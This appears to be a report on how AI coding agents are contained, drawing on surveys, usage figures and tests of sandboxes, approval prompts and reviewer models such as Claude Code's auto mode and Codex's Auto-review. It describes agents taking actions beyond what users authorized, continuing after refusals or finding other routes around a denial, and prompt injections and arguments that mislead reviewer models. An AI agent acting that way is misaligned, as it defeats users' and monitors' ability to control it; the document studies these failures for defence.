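Felt, Ha and colleagues, in *Android Permissions*, surveyed 308 users online and studied 25 in a laboratory. In both groups, 17% looked at the permissions when installing an app. In the laboratory, 42% didn't know that the permission list existed. Survey respondents each answered three multiple-choice questions about what particular permissions allowed, and only 3% got all three right. A right answer had to include every correct option and no wrong ones. About half of the individual answers included at least one correct option.

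Three laboratory participants said they used to read the permission lists but had stopped. About 90% of apps showed one, so a list was hardly a sign of danger. Still, five of the 25 participants could describe in detail an app they had decided not to install because of its permissions. Felt and colleagues hoped that such people could warn others through app reviews, which far more users read.

### Asking at the time of use

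Apple's iOS prompted the user when an app first tried to use something sensitive, such as the phone's location. Android adopted this approach in version 6. A request for location makes more sense to someone who has just opened a map than to someone installing an app, but the answer also covers whatever the app later does with that access.

Wijesekera, Baokar and colleagues (2015), in *Android Permissions Remystified*, studied the requests apps make after that first one. They gave 36 people modified Android phones for a week and recorded 27 million requests for protected resources. Three-quarters came while the user had no sign that the app was running, usually because the screen was off. At the end of the week, the researchers showed participants screenshots from moments when an app had requested something sensitive. Thirty of the 36 said they would have blocked at least one request, and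 the group as a whole would have blocked 35% of the 423 requests shown. The most common reason was that the request was unrelated to the app's purpose.

Phones could not practically prompt users every time an app used a sensitive permission. Earlier researchers had recommended prompts for 12 permissions, and apps used those 213 times an hour per person, or about once every 17 seconds. Fewer than half of these uses led to an app receiving sensitive data, but prompting for only those would still have made the phone unusable.

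Two years later the group tried to predict users' answers. Wijesekera, Baokar and colleagues (2017), in *The Feasibility of Dynamically Granted Permissions*, collected decisions from 131 people over an average of 32 days and compared three policies by how often each matched what the person wanted:

| Policy | Agreement with the user's wishes |
|---|---|
| Accept the whole list at installation | 25% |
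| Ask at first use and remember the answer | 84% |
| Let a trained classifier decide, and ask when it is unsure | At least 95% |

The classifier used the person's earlier decisions, along with clues such as whether the app was on the screen. It was a forerunner of the reviewer models in Claude Code and Cursor, and the researchers proposed it for the same reason, that people couldn't answer so many prompts. But Android already contained the apps, so a mistake by the classifier gave one app one kind of data that the user would have withheld. If a reviewer model wrongly approves a command from an agent without a sandbox, the command can use everything the user can reach. The 95% figure also measures agreement with users, and nobody was trying to fool the classifier.

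### Permission by choosing a file

Some permission systems don't need a separate prompt because the user grants permission in the course of an ordinary task. When a user clicks "attach" in a webmail page, the browser opens a window listing the files on the computer. The page can't see this list and receives only the file the user picks. In Chrome, the browser kernel displays the window, records the choice and blocks the rendering engine from uploading any file the user didn't pick.

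Roesner, Kohno and colleagues extended the idea to cameras, location and other resources in *User-Driven Access Control*. In their design, an app that takes photos includes a camera button that belongs to the operating system. Pressing it gives the app one photo, and the app can't use the camera at any other time. To ensure that the press is genuine, the system prevents the app from covering the button or pressing it itself. The button works only after it has been fully visible in one place for at least 200 milliseconds, which stops an app from slipping it under a finger that is already moving.

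This comes close to least privilege without any approval prompts, but it depends on the user pressing something. A video call can lose its access when the user hangs up. No user action triggers a nightly file backup, so Roesner and colleagues had to give backup apps scheduled or permanent access. They expected this to be rare, since only 5% of the popular Android apps they studied needed permanent access. Wijesekera and colleagues were less hopeful after seeing how often apps used protected resources, and how often they had a legitimate reason to do so without a click. *User Interactions and Permission Use on Android* suggests a compromise in which a user's action is enough for most interactive uses, but background access needs separate approval.

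The file picker also can't control what an app does with a file after receiving it. Roesner and colleagues gave every app network access by default because they thought it was too much to ask most users to judge whether that access was safe, so an app could send the chosen file anywhere.

### Limits added to desktop computers

Windows and Mac programs traditionally ran with all the authority of the person who started them, so any new limit took something away.

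With Windows Vista, Microsoft introduced User Account Control, which showed a prompt before a program could change the system. Most of these prompts concerned something the user had just chosen to do, such as installing a program. Roesner and colleagues argue that people learn to ignore such prompts. After many complaints, Microsoft reduced the number of prompts in Windows 7.

Apple began requiring programs in its Mac App Store to use a sandbox in 2012. The requirement was difficult for programming tools, which often need files from all over the disk. In 2014 the software company Panic released version 2.5 of its web-development program, Coda, outside the store because of problems with the sandbox. We can't tell from one company how common such departures were, but Coda's needs were close to those of a coding agent. Panic could still reach Mac users because they could install programs from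 outside the store.

### Why some limits lasted

The systems differed in who could impose the limits, who had to adapt and how much users noticed.

| System | Who imposed it, and on what | Who had to adapt | What users saw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome's sandbox | Google, on every web page | Google | Almost nothing |
| Site Isolation | Google, on every web page | Google and some extension developers | Slightly higher memory use |
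| Android's install-time lists | Google, on every app | App developers | A list for most apps |
| First-use prompts | Apple and Google, on every app | App developers | One prompt per app and type of data |
| File picker | The browser or operating system, on web pages and apps | Its maker | A choice they had to make anyway |
| User Account Control | Microsoft, on changes to Windows | Users and program developers | Frequent prompts |
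| Mac App Store sandbox | Apple, only on programs in its store | Program developers | Missing features in some programs |

Isolation lasted best where developers could not opt out. Websites had to run in Chrome's sandbox to reach Chrome's users, but Mac developers could avoid the App Store's sandbox by selling the same program elsewhere.

Chrome's sandbox was also easier to adopt because it took little away from legitimate web pages. Websites had never been allowed to open a user's files freely, so developers hadn't written pages that depended on it, and the sandbox enforced that existing restriction. Plug-ins did depend on wider access, and Google exempted them. Android's designers had a similar advantage because they could isolate apps before developers had written any.

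Users tolerated limits they rarely saw. The weakest part of Android's system was the permission list that they had to read, while the isolation underneath it worked without their attention. Chrome's developers did nearly all the work of Site Isolation themselves, and they could justify spending five years on it because it protected every desktop Chrome user.

With so few cases, and some of the world's largest companies behind the successful ones, it is hard to tell which condition mattered most. But the cases fit the pattern among coding agents, which builders contain more tightly on their own servers than on users' laptops. Apple and Microsoft also had trouble restricting programs on computers where existing programs were built to run with full access.

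### Where agents differ

An agent, unlike an app, has no fixed purpose, which is the usual objection to this comparison. That is a serious problem for anything like Android's permission lists, which a developer has to write in advance. It is less of a problem for Chrome's sandbox. A browser also loads pages whose behavior isn't known in advance, and Google had Chrome apply the same coarse limits to every page rather than try to predict what each would do.

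Those limits worked because a page only has to draw on the screen, fetch data and occasionally receive a file. But an agent is useful largely because it can work with the user's files, programs and accounts, which Chrome's sandbox keeps out of reach. A fixed sandbox can't stop a coding agent from ruining the project it is working on, though it can still stop the agent from changing files outside that project.

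Agent builders do share one of Google's advantages. Google didn't own Windows when it released Chrome, but it could use Windows's security features to confine its own rendering engine. Similarly, the builder of a coding agent can confine the commands its harness runs, as OpenAI and Cursor do by default, but the builder can't confine an email service or a cloud provider this way.

Android checks permissions when an app makes a request with a clear meaning, such as reading the contacts. Browser agents are harder to check because they often act through clicks and keystrokes, and the same click might open a message or buy a plane ticket. Christodorescu and colleagues call this a fuzzy security boundary. They point to ceLLMate, an experimental sandbox that checks the messages the browser sends to a website, where reading and buying look different. Writing those checks requires information from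 the website's developers, whereas Chrome's sandbox succeeded partly because it needed nothing from them.

Agents also mix sources that a browser can keep apart. Chrome tracks which site a page came from, so it can put a bank's page and an attacker's page in different processes. Christodorescu and colleagues observe that the origin of an agent's instructions is hard to establish. The user's request, a tool's documentation and the text of a web page all end up in the same conversation, and the agent may need to follow instructions from any of them. Separate processes can protect the user's other data from a hijacked agent, but they can't separate good instructions from bad ones within the same conversation.

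The file picker may be easier to adapt. Attaching a document to a chat already works this way, and so does opening a project folder in Codex, though that choice is broader because it also determines where the agent can write. For the failing test that needs cloud data, a provider could let the developer pick one bucket from a list and give the agent permission to read only that bucket. The provider would have to build this picker, and the developer would have to know which bucket the test uses. If the agent found that it needed the data after she had left her desk, it would have to wait for her unless it already had wider access.

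## How developers handle approvals and sandboxes

Few Android users in the earlier studies looked at an app's permissions, and many misunderstood them. Programmers should do better with a coding agent, because they can usually read the command they are approving. Anthropic counted on this when it launched Claude Code. *How we contain Claude across products* explains that the typical user was a developer who understood shell commands and already installed untrusted packages several times a week. Even so, the company saw approval fatigue within weeks.

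### Approval records from Claude Code

In August 2026, Anthropic reported that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, up from the figure of about 93% it gave earlier in the year. Users may have become less attentive, but the model may also have proposed fewer bad commands, or the mix of users may have changed.

A high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. If 97 of every 100 commands are harmless and useful, an attentive user will approve 97 of them. OpenAI's reviewer model, which isn't subject to fatigue, approves about 99% of the requests it receives. Anthropic also found that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for approval, so they are willing to reject what the agent proposes. But a plan is easier to judge than a command, and users may reject a plan just because they prefer another approach. Anthropic has more direct evidence from an experiment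 with 1,053 paid testers, most of whom approved a dangerous command when one appeared.

Many users have also arranged to see fewer prompts:

- By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written an allow-rule, which lets matching shell commands run without a prompt. The share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.
- 62% of users had either used bypass mode or chosen "don't ask again" for a shell command.
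- 25% of interactive sessions started in bypass mode.

A single click is enough to put someone among the 62%, so that figure is a poor measure of habits. The 25% is a better measure of regular use, although it counts sessions rather than people. Some of those sessions may also be well contained, because Anthropic publishes a ready-made container for running the agent unattended without prompts. A developer who uses bypass mode there has replaced approval with containment. Anthropic's figures don't separate such sessions from ones with full access to a laptop.

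These settings also affect the approval rate, because a session in bypass mode produces no prompts to approve. The 97% rate applies only to users who still see prompts, and only to commands their allow-rules don't cover.

According to Anthropic, experienced users approve actions automatically about twice as often as new users, but they also interrupt the agent more often while it works. They seem to check fewer individual steps and watch the agent's overall progress. This works well when an agent has misunderstood the task, because its mistakes build up over several minutes. It offers much less protection against a single command that deletes a database, because the command may finish before anyone reacts.

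### Rules that allow almost anything

A narrow allow-rule, such as one that only lets the agent run a project's tests, would fit least privilege fairly well, but many of the rules in Claude Code are much broader. Anthropic found that 5% of users allow any shell command and another 43% allow every command that starts an interpreter such as Python or Node. If these are percentages of all users, nearly everyone who wrote a rule wrote a very broad one. If they are percentages of only the users who wrote rules, about a quarter of all users have a very broad rule.

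An interpreter runs whatever program it receives. A rule that allows every command beginning with "python" lets the agent run a test script, but also a Python program that empties the home folder, uploads a file or starts any other command on the computer. The agent may have just written that program itself.

Reading every prompt wouldn't fully solve this. Zhong and colleagues give the example of a prompt for "python3 setup.py", which looks routine, but approving it runs whatever code the script contains, so the user would have to open the script to judge it. They found that weak user review contributed to the problem in 105 of the 290 reports they analyzed. Approval was automatic in 80 of those, and the prompt gave the user too little information in 31, with some reports in both groups.

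OpenAI found the same habit among its own staff. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) describes a "sizable minority" of internal Codex users who allowed every command beginning with "python". Such a rule does more damage in Codex than in Claude Code with its sandbox off, because it lets the command run outside a sandbox that would otherwise confine it. One employee's settings always allowed a command that starts a second copy of Codex in bypass mode. These users work for the company that makes the agent, so they probably didn't choose these settings mainly out of ignorance.

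Cursor saw users make similar mistakes with commands that look harmless, such as "find", which searches for files but can also delete them or run another command on each one.

People probably write broad rules because narrow ones save so little time. An agent seldom types exactly the same command twice, so a rule that matches only one version will rarely apply again. Anthropic overrides some broad rules. In auto mode, Claude Code suspends any allow-rule broad enough to run arbitrary code and sends the commands it covers to the reviewer model. The rule applies again when the user leaves auto mode.

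### Fewer interruptions with a sandbox

Sandboxes can reduce permission prompts without relying on such rules. Anthropic says Claude Code's sandbox cut them by 84%. In a February 2026 post, *Implementing a secure sandbox for local agents*, Cursor described fewer interruptions as one aim of its sandbox. *An AI coding agent that can't run shell commands* reports Cursor's finding that sandboxed agents stopped 40% less often than unsandboxed ones.

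Trębacz and colleagues give a more detailed picture with a snapshot of 10,000 actions by Codex inside OpenAI:

| What happened | Actions |
|---|---|
| Stayed inside the sandbox and ran without review | 9,280 |
| Needed to go beyond the sandbox and went to the reviewer model | 720 |
| Reviewer approved | 713 |
| Reviewer denied | 7 |

After four of the seven denials, the agent continued in a safer way. After the other three, it stopped and asked the user. The sandbox let about 93% of actions go ahead without approval. The remaining 720 requests would all have interrupted someone, but the reviewer reduced the interruptions to 3. OpenAI calls the snapshot illustrative and warns that the ratios depend on the task, the environment and the sandbox settings.

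Anthropic counted prompts, while Cursor counted how often agents stopped, which they may do for reasons other than a prompt. All three companies also chose which numbers to publish about their own products. But the figures all show that a sandbox can save users a lot of clicking, which is good evidence that containment doesn't always make agents less convenient to use.

Whether a sandbox is convenient depends on how the user would otherwise work. Suppose a developer sees 100 approval prompts a day. If Anthropic's 84% reduction applies to her, a sandbox leaves her with 16. A colleague who works in bypass mode sees none, so the same sandbox would give him 16 more prompts, and he would also have to work out why some commands fail. He would experience it only as a nuisance, even though it would protect him more than her, because he has no other check on the agent.

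The remaining prompts may also interrupt the commands a developer most needs. In *Deep dive on sandbox*, a thread on Cursor's forum, a user complained that the agent already reads and edits files with its own tools, so he needed the terminal mainly for cloud commands and integration tests. For those, he found the sandbox "just a useless obstacle". A reply defended it as a physical limit on what the agent's shell commands can do. One complaint doesn't show how common the problem is, but the developer whose failing test needs cloud data could have the same problem, because a sandbox that spares her many prompts about local files can still block the command her task depends on.

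This kind of frustration can lead users to turn containment off. Trębacz and colleagues list users switching to Codex's Full Access mode as one of the main risks of a strict default. The requests that need approval are often ordinary network calls or simple Python scripts, and waiting for approval can make long background sessions impossible. Anthropic explains that before auto mode, Claude Code users who were tired of prompts had a similar choice between the sandbox and bypass mode. Gusto, one of Anthropic's customers, adopted auto mode because permission fatigue was pushing its engineers toward skipping the checks.

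A somewhat looser sandbox that people keep on may therefore contain agents better than a strict one they turn off. Neither company has published how many users turned off a sandbox because it blocked their work, and that number would be a better test of this explanation than the prompt counts.

### How developers decide on a request

Usage records contain counts of clicks but not the reasons for them. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026 and used the interviews to design a survey. They recruited through professional contacts, social media and Reddit. The survey had 115 respondents, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. About half of them came from Sweden or Brazil, and nobody was paid.

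Nearly half of the respondents (47.7%) said they read permission requests carefully, while a third said they skimmed them and a fifth said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, which is probably an underestimate because people had to notice the change in themselves and admit it. On a separate question about permissions in general, 70.1% said they paid close attention. People may well overestimate how attentive they are when a particular prompt appears.

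Time pressure came up often in the interviews. One participant complained that having to click something every ten seconds defeated the point of using an agent. Another said that with a task due in three hours, he wouldn't read anything and would ship the code if it worked when he tested it.

Even so, most respondents didn't treat all requests alike. About three-quarters looked harder at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 63.6% did so when a request was unexpected. Their answers about what they would allow were also fairly strict:

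| Response | Type of request or setting | Share of respondents |
|---|---|---|
| More likely to grant | Read-only access | 98.1% |
| More likely to grant | Agent in a controlled or isolated environment | 82.2% |
| More likely to grant | Clearly bounded access | 81.3% |
| Less likely to grant | Deleting files | 69.2% |
| Less likely to grant | Action that doesn't fit the task | 67.3% |
| Would never grant | Sensitive data | 61.7% |
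| Would never grant | Email or other personal information | 58.9% |
| Would never grant | Administrator ("root") access | 56.1% |

Many of these developers have probably already given their agents access they say they would never grant. Codex and Cursor restrict what sandboxed commands can write much more than what they can read, so a developer who would refuse to let an agent read her credentials may never be asked. The strong preference for read-only access has a similar weakness, because an agent only has to read a secret to be able to leak it.

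Isolation made people more willing to grant permissions, and three interviewees said they paid less attention when the agent worked in a controlled environment. That is sensible if the environment limits the damage the agent can do, but not if the user wrongly assumes it protects private files.

Salerno and colleagues also heard about harm that a prompt had failed to prevent. One participant gave an agent access to a whole workspace and asked it to change one project, but it also changed others. It had permission for all these edits, so only narrower access or closer supervision would have stopped it. Another participant refused several requests from Codex while debugging. The agent stopped asking but carried on, and he couldn't tell whether it was respecting his refusals or had found a way around them.

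OpenAI's figures treat an agent's recovery after a denial as a success, but some recoveries work around the denial. If the reviewer denies an upload to a public site and the agent saves the file locally, the user will probably be pleased. If a user refuses access to a password file and the agent gets the password from somewhere else, it has obeyed only in a narrow sense. Salerno and colleagues want users to be able to reject a whole approach as well as a single action. Removing the agent's access to the password would block the approach more reliably, provided the agent can't reach another copy.

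They also warn builders against treating repeated approvals as a sign of what users want, because users may be tired or facing a deadline. The same caution applies to the 62% of Claude Code users who have used bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again". Their choices show that they wanted fewer interruptions, but not that they wanted to give the agent wide access. When asked to choose among improvements, 56.1% of Salerno's respondents chose finer control over permissions or resources. One wanted to restrict agents to selected folders and tools so that he wouldn't have to pay attention all the time.

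### Careful code review and careless approvals

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) found little sign that developers' habit of checking code before they accept it carries over to an agent's actions. In August and September 2026, the study surveyed 203 people who used coding agents, 124 recruited through social media and referrals and 79 through Prolific, a service that supplies paid research participants. About 64% lived in the United States, and 79% used Claude Code.

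The survey asked how often respondents approved seven types of action without close review. The share answering "often" or "very often" ranged from 21% for reading secrets or other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet, outside services or connected tools. For at least one type, 64% gave one of those answers. That figure was 61% among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code and 67% among the others, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

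The 64% sounds worse than it is, since one of the seven types was enough for a respondent to count. Approving familiar actions quickly can also be reasonable, as Wu and colleagues acknowledge. Respondents who inspected diffs, which show exactly what has changed in a file, were less likely to approve four of the riskier types of action with little scrutiny. Code review gives developers a finished text they can return to, whereas at an approval prompt they must predict a command's effect in the middle of other work. A preview of an action's effects might help less careful reviewers too, but Wu and colleagues leave that for future experiments.

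Knowing about the dangers didn't seem to make developers more careful. Of the respondents who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which could affect both how many problems they hear about and how many prompts they face. Developers of safety-critical systems also reported less careful approval than others for six of the seven types of action. We can't tell from the survey what causes these patterns, and they may partly reflect differences in how people answer surveys. Still, they suggest that training developers about the risks may not fix the problems with approval prompts.

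Of the respondents, 53% restricted what their agents could access, 63% required approval or warnings before risky actions, and only 20% logged or audited what agents did. Wu and colleagues tested 110 combinations of development activity and safeguard and found no significant link in any of them, though with 203 respondents they could have missed a weak one. This gives no sign that developers treat containment as a substitute for supervision, because if they did, those who gave agents the most autonomy should have used more safeguards. Agent builders, by contrast, seem to treat sandboxes as a substitute for approval prompts.

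Differences between developers explained about 28% of the variation in how much autonomy they gave their agents, while differences between activities such as testing and planning explained about 2%. Each developer seems to keep much the same level of trust across tasks rather than fitting permissions to each one, and many products encourage this by setting permissions for a whole session or project.

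Wu and colleagues also asked what would make developers willing to grant agents more autonomy. Of the 175 usable answers, 66% mentioned more reliable agents, and 59% mentioned agents that were bounded, observable or reversible. The 59% overstates the demand for containment because it includes observability (seeing what an agent does and why), which 35% of answers mentioned. Limits came up in 34% of answers, though this category included approval checkpoints as well as restricted access. Reversibility, including rollback and sandboxes, came up in 19%.

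### Companies that deploy agents

Nearly all of this evidence comes from programmers using coding tools. People who use agents for office work are less likely to understand a shell command, which is the reason Anthropic gives for not relying on approval prompts in Claude Cowork. Several surveys cover the managers who control agents' access, but security vendors with products to sell commissioned much of this research.

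Enterprise Management Associates surveyed 202 technology and security leaders for Cequence, which sells security for AI agents. According to TechInformed, they worked at organizations with at least 1,000 employees that were deploying or evaluating agents. *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that 94% were at least somewhat confident that their agents had no more access than they needed, but only 32.7% gave agents least-privilege access. About a third checked whether an agent had authority for an action at the moment it acted. Cequence says the other two-thirds ran agents on broad standing permissions, which some reviewed periodically and others rarely or never.

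The gap is striking, but "at least somewhat confident" is a low bar, and a manager may think an agent's access is about right without having started from no access and added permissions only as needed. The survey also found that about 30% of agent pilots had stalled or ended, and that many organizations hadn't removed the unused credentials and production access they had set up for those pilots.

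Syskit, which sells tools for managing Microsoft 365, surveyed 327 people responsible for that software at American and British organizations with at least 500 employees. Poireault (2026) reports in *Most Organizations Skip Permissions Reviews Before Deploying AI Tools* that 43% had thoroughly reviewed permissions before deploying AI tools on their data, and only 22% had a formal policy on what agents could access. However, just 9% said they let an agent inherit all the permissions of the person who deployed it, which suggests that this crudest form of overbroad access was uncommon.

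Narrow permissions for the agent may not help much if the company's existing permissions are too broad. In the same survey, 41% of organizations had internal sites that every employee could open without restriction, and 35% said former employees' files were still available to active users. An employee would have had to know that such a file existed and look for it, but an agent can find it while answering an unrelated question. Limiting the agent then means correcting years of decisions about what people can see, which is a much bigger job than choosing settings for one new product.

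Zorz (2026), in *AI agent permissions are outrunning security*, reports on the largest of these surveys, which covered 1,100 IT and security decision-makers. Of these, 70% let AI take actions that would have required human approval a year earlier. Most agreed that limiting what AI can access matters more than trying to predict every threat. But only a quarter named an explicit definition of what an agent is permitted to do as one of their two main controls, making it the least common choice. Instructions and constraints built into the AI ranked near the top.

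Outside containment and human oversight also ranked near the top, so the result doesn't clearly show a preference for behavioral guardrails. Respondents appear to favor containment in general but avoid the work of writing down each agent's permissions. Raghu Nandakumara of Illumio, which sells network containment, gave Zorz a plausible explanation. He said a new agent's needs are hard to define, and nobody wants to disrupt the work that makes it useful. Companies plan to tighten its access once they understand it better, he said, but "that day rarely comes".

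## Tests of approval prompts and reviewer models

When an agent has broad access, a person or a reviewer model has to recognize a dangerous action before it happens. In 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and several academic groups measured how often people and models do this. Reviewer models did much better than people clicking through prompts, but they did much worse when the user's request didn't say how much the agent was allowed to do.

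### How auto mode and Auto-review decide

Claude Code's auto mode sorts the agent's proposed actions before any reviewer model sees them. Anthropic described the steps in March 2026:

1. File reads, text searches and anything that the user's own narrow rules allow go ahead at once.
2. So do edits inside the project, which the user can check later through version control.
3. Everything else goes to the reviewer, which first acts as a fast filter. It answers only yes or no, and its instructions tell it to block when in doubt.
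4. If the filter flags an action, the same model looks at it again and reasons step by step before deciding.

When the reviewer blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer approach rather than work around the block. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. If Anthropic's server fails to return a verdict, Claude Code denies the action, which is stricter than its default when the sandbox fails to start.

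The reviewer sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's prose or its tool results. Anthropic removes the prose so that the agent can't talk the reviewer into a bad decision, for example by writing that the user had implicitly approved a deletion. It removes the tool results because attackers plant instructions in them. The reviewer can often recognize a bad action without the tool results. For example, sending a project's secrets to an outside address looks wrong whatever prompted it.

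Anthropic also tried giving the reviewer other combinations of inputs. The reviewer caught fewer overeager actions when the prose and tool results were included. It had the lowest miss rate when it saw only tool calls, but it then blocked actions the user had plainly asked for.

Because tool results are hidden from the reviewer, it can't check some facts. If a user says "cancel my job" and the agent cancels one by its number, the reviewer can't check whether the agent looked the number up or made it up. Anthropic says that by August 2026 it had given the reviewer some of the missing facts, such as whether the destination of a code upload was public or private and whether a command might discard unsaved changes to the project.

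An injection detector separately checks the tool results and warns the acting agent. An attacker therefore has to evade the detector and get the agent to propose an action that the reviewer will accept as what the user wanted.

In Codex, the reviewer judges only requests to go beyond the sandbox. OpenAI's *Auto-review* explains that the reviewer is a Codex agent that reads the acting agent's visible messages and tool results, but not its hidden reasoning, and can run its own read-only checks. This access lets it find out, for example, who owns a job before approving a request to cancel it, but also exposes it to planted text and to the acting agent's arguments.

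Turning on Auto-review doesn't widen the sandbox. Each approval covers a particular request, and the rest of the agent's work stays confined. But the reviewer doesn't check actions inside the sandbox, including any that damage the project's own files.

### One dangerous command among the prompts

Anthropic compared how people and auto mode handled the same dangerous commands. It hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study in a specially prepared test environment. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. The command never ran. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behavior.

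The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands and auto mode caught 89%. Anthropic's totals are enough to work out how the two overlapped:

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers refused only 5% of the commands that auto mode missed, compared with about 15% of those it blocked. Requiring both a tester and the reviewer to approve every command would have raised the catch rate only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

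Early in a session, testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands. After 50 or more prompts, they blocked about 5%, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. Approval fatigue would produce this pattern, but it may explain only part of the drop because the testers who got through 50 prompts may have been hastier from the start.

The main weakness of the experiment is that the testers had nothing to lose by approving a deletion in someone else's test environment, whereas a developer working on her company's database has good reason to read the command. But people tend to be more careful when they know they're being evaluated, and working developers face prompts for months, not for one session. It's hard to say which effect is larger.

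The 89% catch rate is for clearly dangerous commands, so auto mode would probably do worse on borderline ones. A catch rate alone also doesn't show whether a reviewer is usable, since one that blocked everything would catch 100%. Anthropic measured false blocks in separate tests.

The experiment had no sandbox condition. A sandbox could have made some of the dangerous commands harmless and would also have removed many of the routine prompts that came before them. Including a group of testers who worked in a sandbox would have shown whether people read prompts more carefully when they see fewer of them.

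People can do much better than 13.6% in other conditions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of those seven. In a second group, a model allowed some actions and referred the rest to participants, who blocked 53.9% of the overreaching ones. The model had referred all seven, so every miss was a participant's decision.

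Yan's participants had more reason to stay alert, because more than a third of the actions were overreach, plain-language descriptions gave the recipient or the amount, and the study took about 11 minutes. The overreach was also milder than Anthropic's dangerous commands. In the group that reviewed every action, 88% allowed the assistant to make an unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight, and 35% let it read recent bank transactions.

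A third group wrote rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They chose "ask" for 81% of the rules, which put off the decision until the assistant asked, and then approved two-thirds of the overreaching actions it asked about. This group blocked only about 40% of the overreach.

In May and June 2026, Anthropic also examined sessions from real work that its safety systems had flagged for review. Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. "Serious" meant at least as bad as deleting rows from a production database. These figures are weaker evidence than the experiment because users may have chosen different modes for different kinds of work, and a model graded the sessions.

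### What the error rates mean in use

In March 2026, Anthropic published tests of the reviewer on three sets of actions. The first had 10,000 real tool calls from Anthropic employees' sessions. The second had 52 real overeager actions that an employee had refused or someone had flagged afterward. The third had 1,000 synthetic attempts to steal data, many disguised.

| Result | Fast filter alone | Filter and second look |
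|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Real overeager actions missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| Synthetic data thefts missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

Suppose an agent proposes 10,000 harmless actions and 100 dangerous ones. If the dangerous actions resemble the overeager set, the full reviewer would:

- block 10,000 × 0.4% = 40 harmless actions
- block 100 × 83% = 83 dangerous actions
- let 100 × 17% = 17 dangerous actions run

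If the 100 dangerous actions were data thefts like the synthetic ones, about 6 would run. If testers like those in Anthropic's experiment reviewed each action, about 86 would run.

The fast filter alone would let only about 7 of the 100 overeager actions through, but it would also block 850 harmless ones. By adding the second look, Anthropic let through about 10 more overeager actions but avoided 810 false blocks. After a false block, the agent usually has to retry once, and the user may never notice. But 850 false blocks would repeatedly trip the limit on consecutive blocks and bring the approval prompts back.

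The 17% figure is uncertain because it comes from only 52 actions, about 9 of which got through. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The set also can't include dangerous actions that nobody noticed.

With a 17% miss rate, these actions cause harm about six times less often, but the harm is just as severe when one gets through. Anthropic considers auto mode a substantial improvement for people who would otherwise use bypass mode, but arguably a step backward for those who check every action carefully. It recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

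Trębacz and colleagues tested OpenAI's Auto-review on synthetic cases. It caught 90.3% of overeager actions and 99.3% of prompt injections that tried to run an attacker's code, expose secrets or upload data. The rate for attacks fell to 90.2% when destructive deletions and data tampering were included. OpenAI says the reviewer allowed most of the missed cases because it rated them as not serious enough to block, and its researchers often agreed.

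OpenAI's 90.3% and Anthropic's 83% don't show that OpenAI has the better reviewer, because OpenAI used synthetic cases while Anthropic used real ones, and in Codex the sandbox handles many actions before the reviewer sees anything. OpenAI's own security testers also found ways to mislead Auto-review into approving commands.

Reviewer models can improve without users changing their settings. In a two-week pilot with Anthropic, the AI safety company Apollo Research inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic used some of the successful attacks to strengthen its reviewer, and the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. On attacks Anthropic had not seen, the new version caught about half of those the old version had missed. It also missed about 2% of those the old version had caught. Access keys with fewer permissions and stricter sandboxes usually have to fit each user's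 work, so a builder can't improve containment for everyone at once as easily.

### Requests that leave the limits unstated

Reviewers did much worse in independent tests with ambiguous requests. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code 128 tasks, such as cleaning up old files or restarting services. Each task had a clear goal, but the requests were written to leave some doubt about which files or services the agent could touch. Auto mode let through 81% of the actions that went beyond what the user had authorized.

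Part of the problem was that edits inside the project skipped review. These edits made up 36.8% of all actions that changed something. When the usual command-line tool was missing, agents often got the same result by editing the files that recorded the system's state. The reviewer also missed 70.3% of the out-of-bounds actions it did examine and blocked 31.9% of the permitted ones. Ji and colleagues attribute the gap between their 81% and Anthropic's 17% to the different tasks, and don't think the figures contradict each other.

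In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used the same 128 tasks in November to test newer versions of Claude Code, Codex and another coding agent, Qwen Code. They set Codex up so that its reviewer also judged changes inside the sandbox, which it normally doesn't see. They then added a sentence to each request stating its limits and had the reviewers judge the recorded actions again.

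| Product | Out-of-bounds actions approved | Permitted actions blocked | Approved once the limits were stated | Blocked once the limits were stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 54% | 37% | 8% | 2% |
| Codex | 93% | 10% | 20–26% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 31% | 20% | 2% |

With the original requests, none of the three reviewers was significantly more likely to block an out-of-bounds action than a permitted one. The samples were small, with only 24 out-of-bounds actions for Claude Code, but the results are still poor.

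Yang and colleagues' explanation is that 132 of the 143 out-of-bounds actions broke a rule that appeared in neither the request nor the results of earlier tool calls. In one task, the user asked the agent to delete old experiment files for a range of tickets. Under the answer key, the agent could delete only that user's own files, but this limit wasn't in the request. A careful colleague who didn't know the rule might have approved the deletion too.

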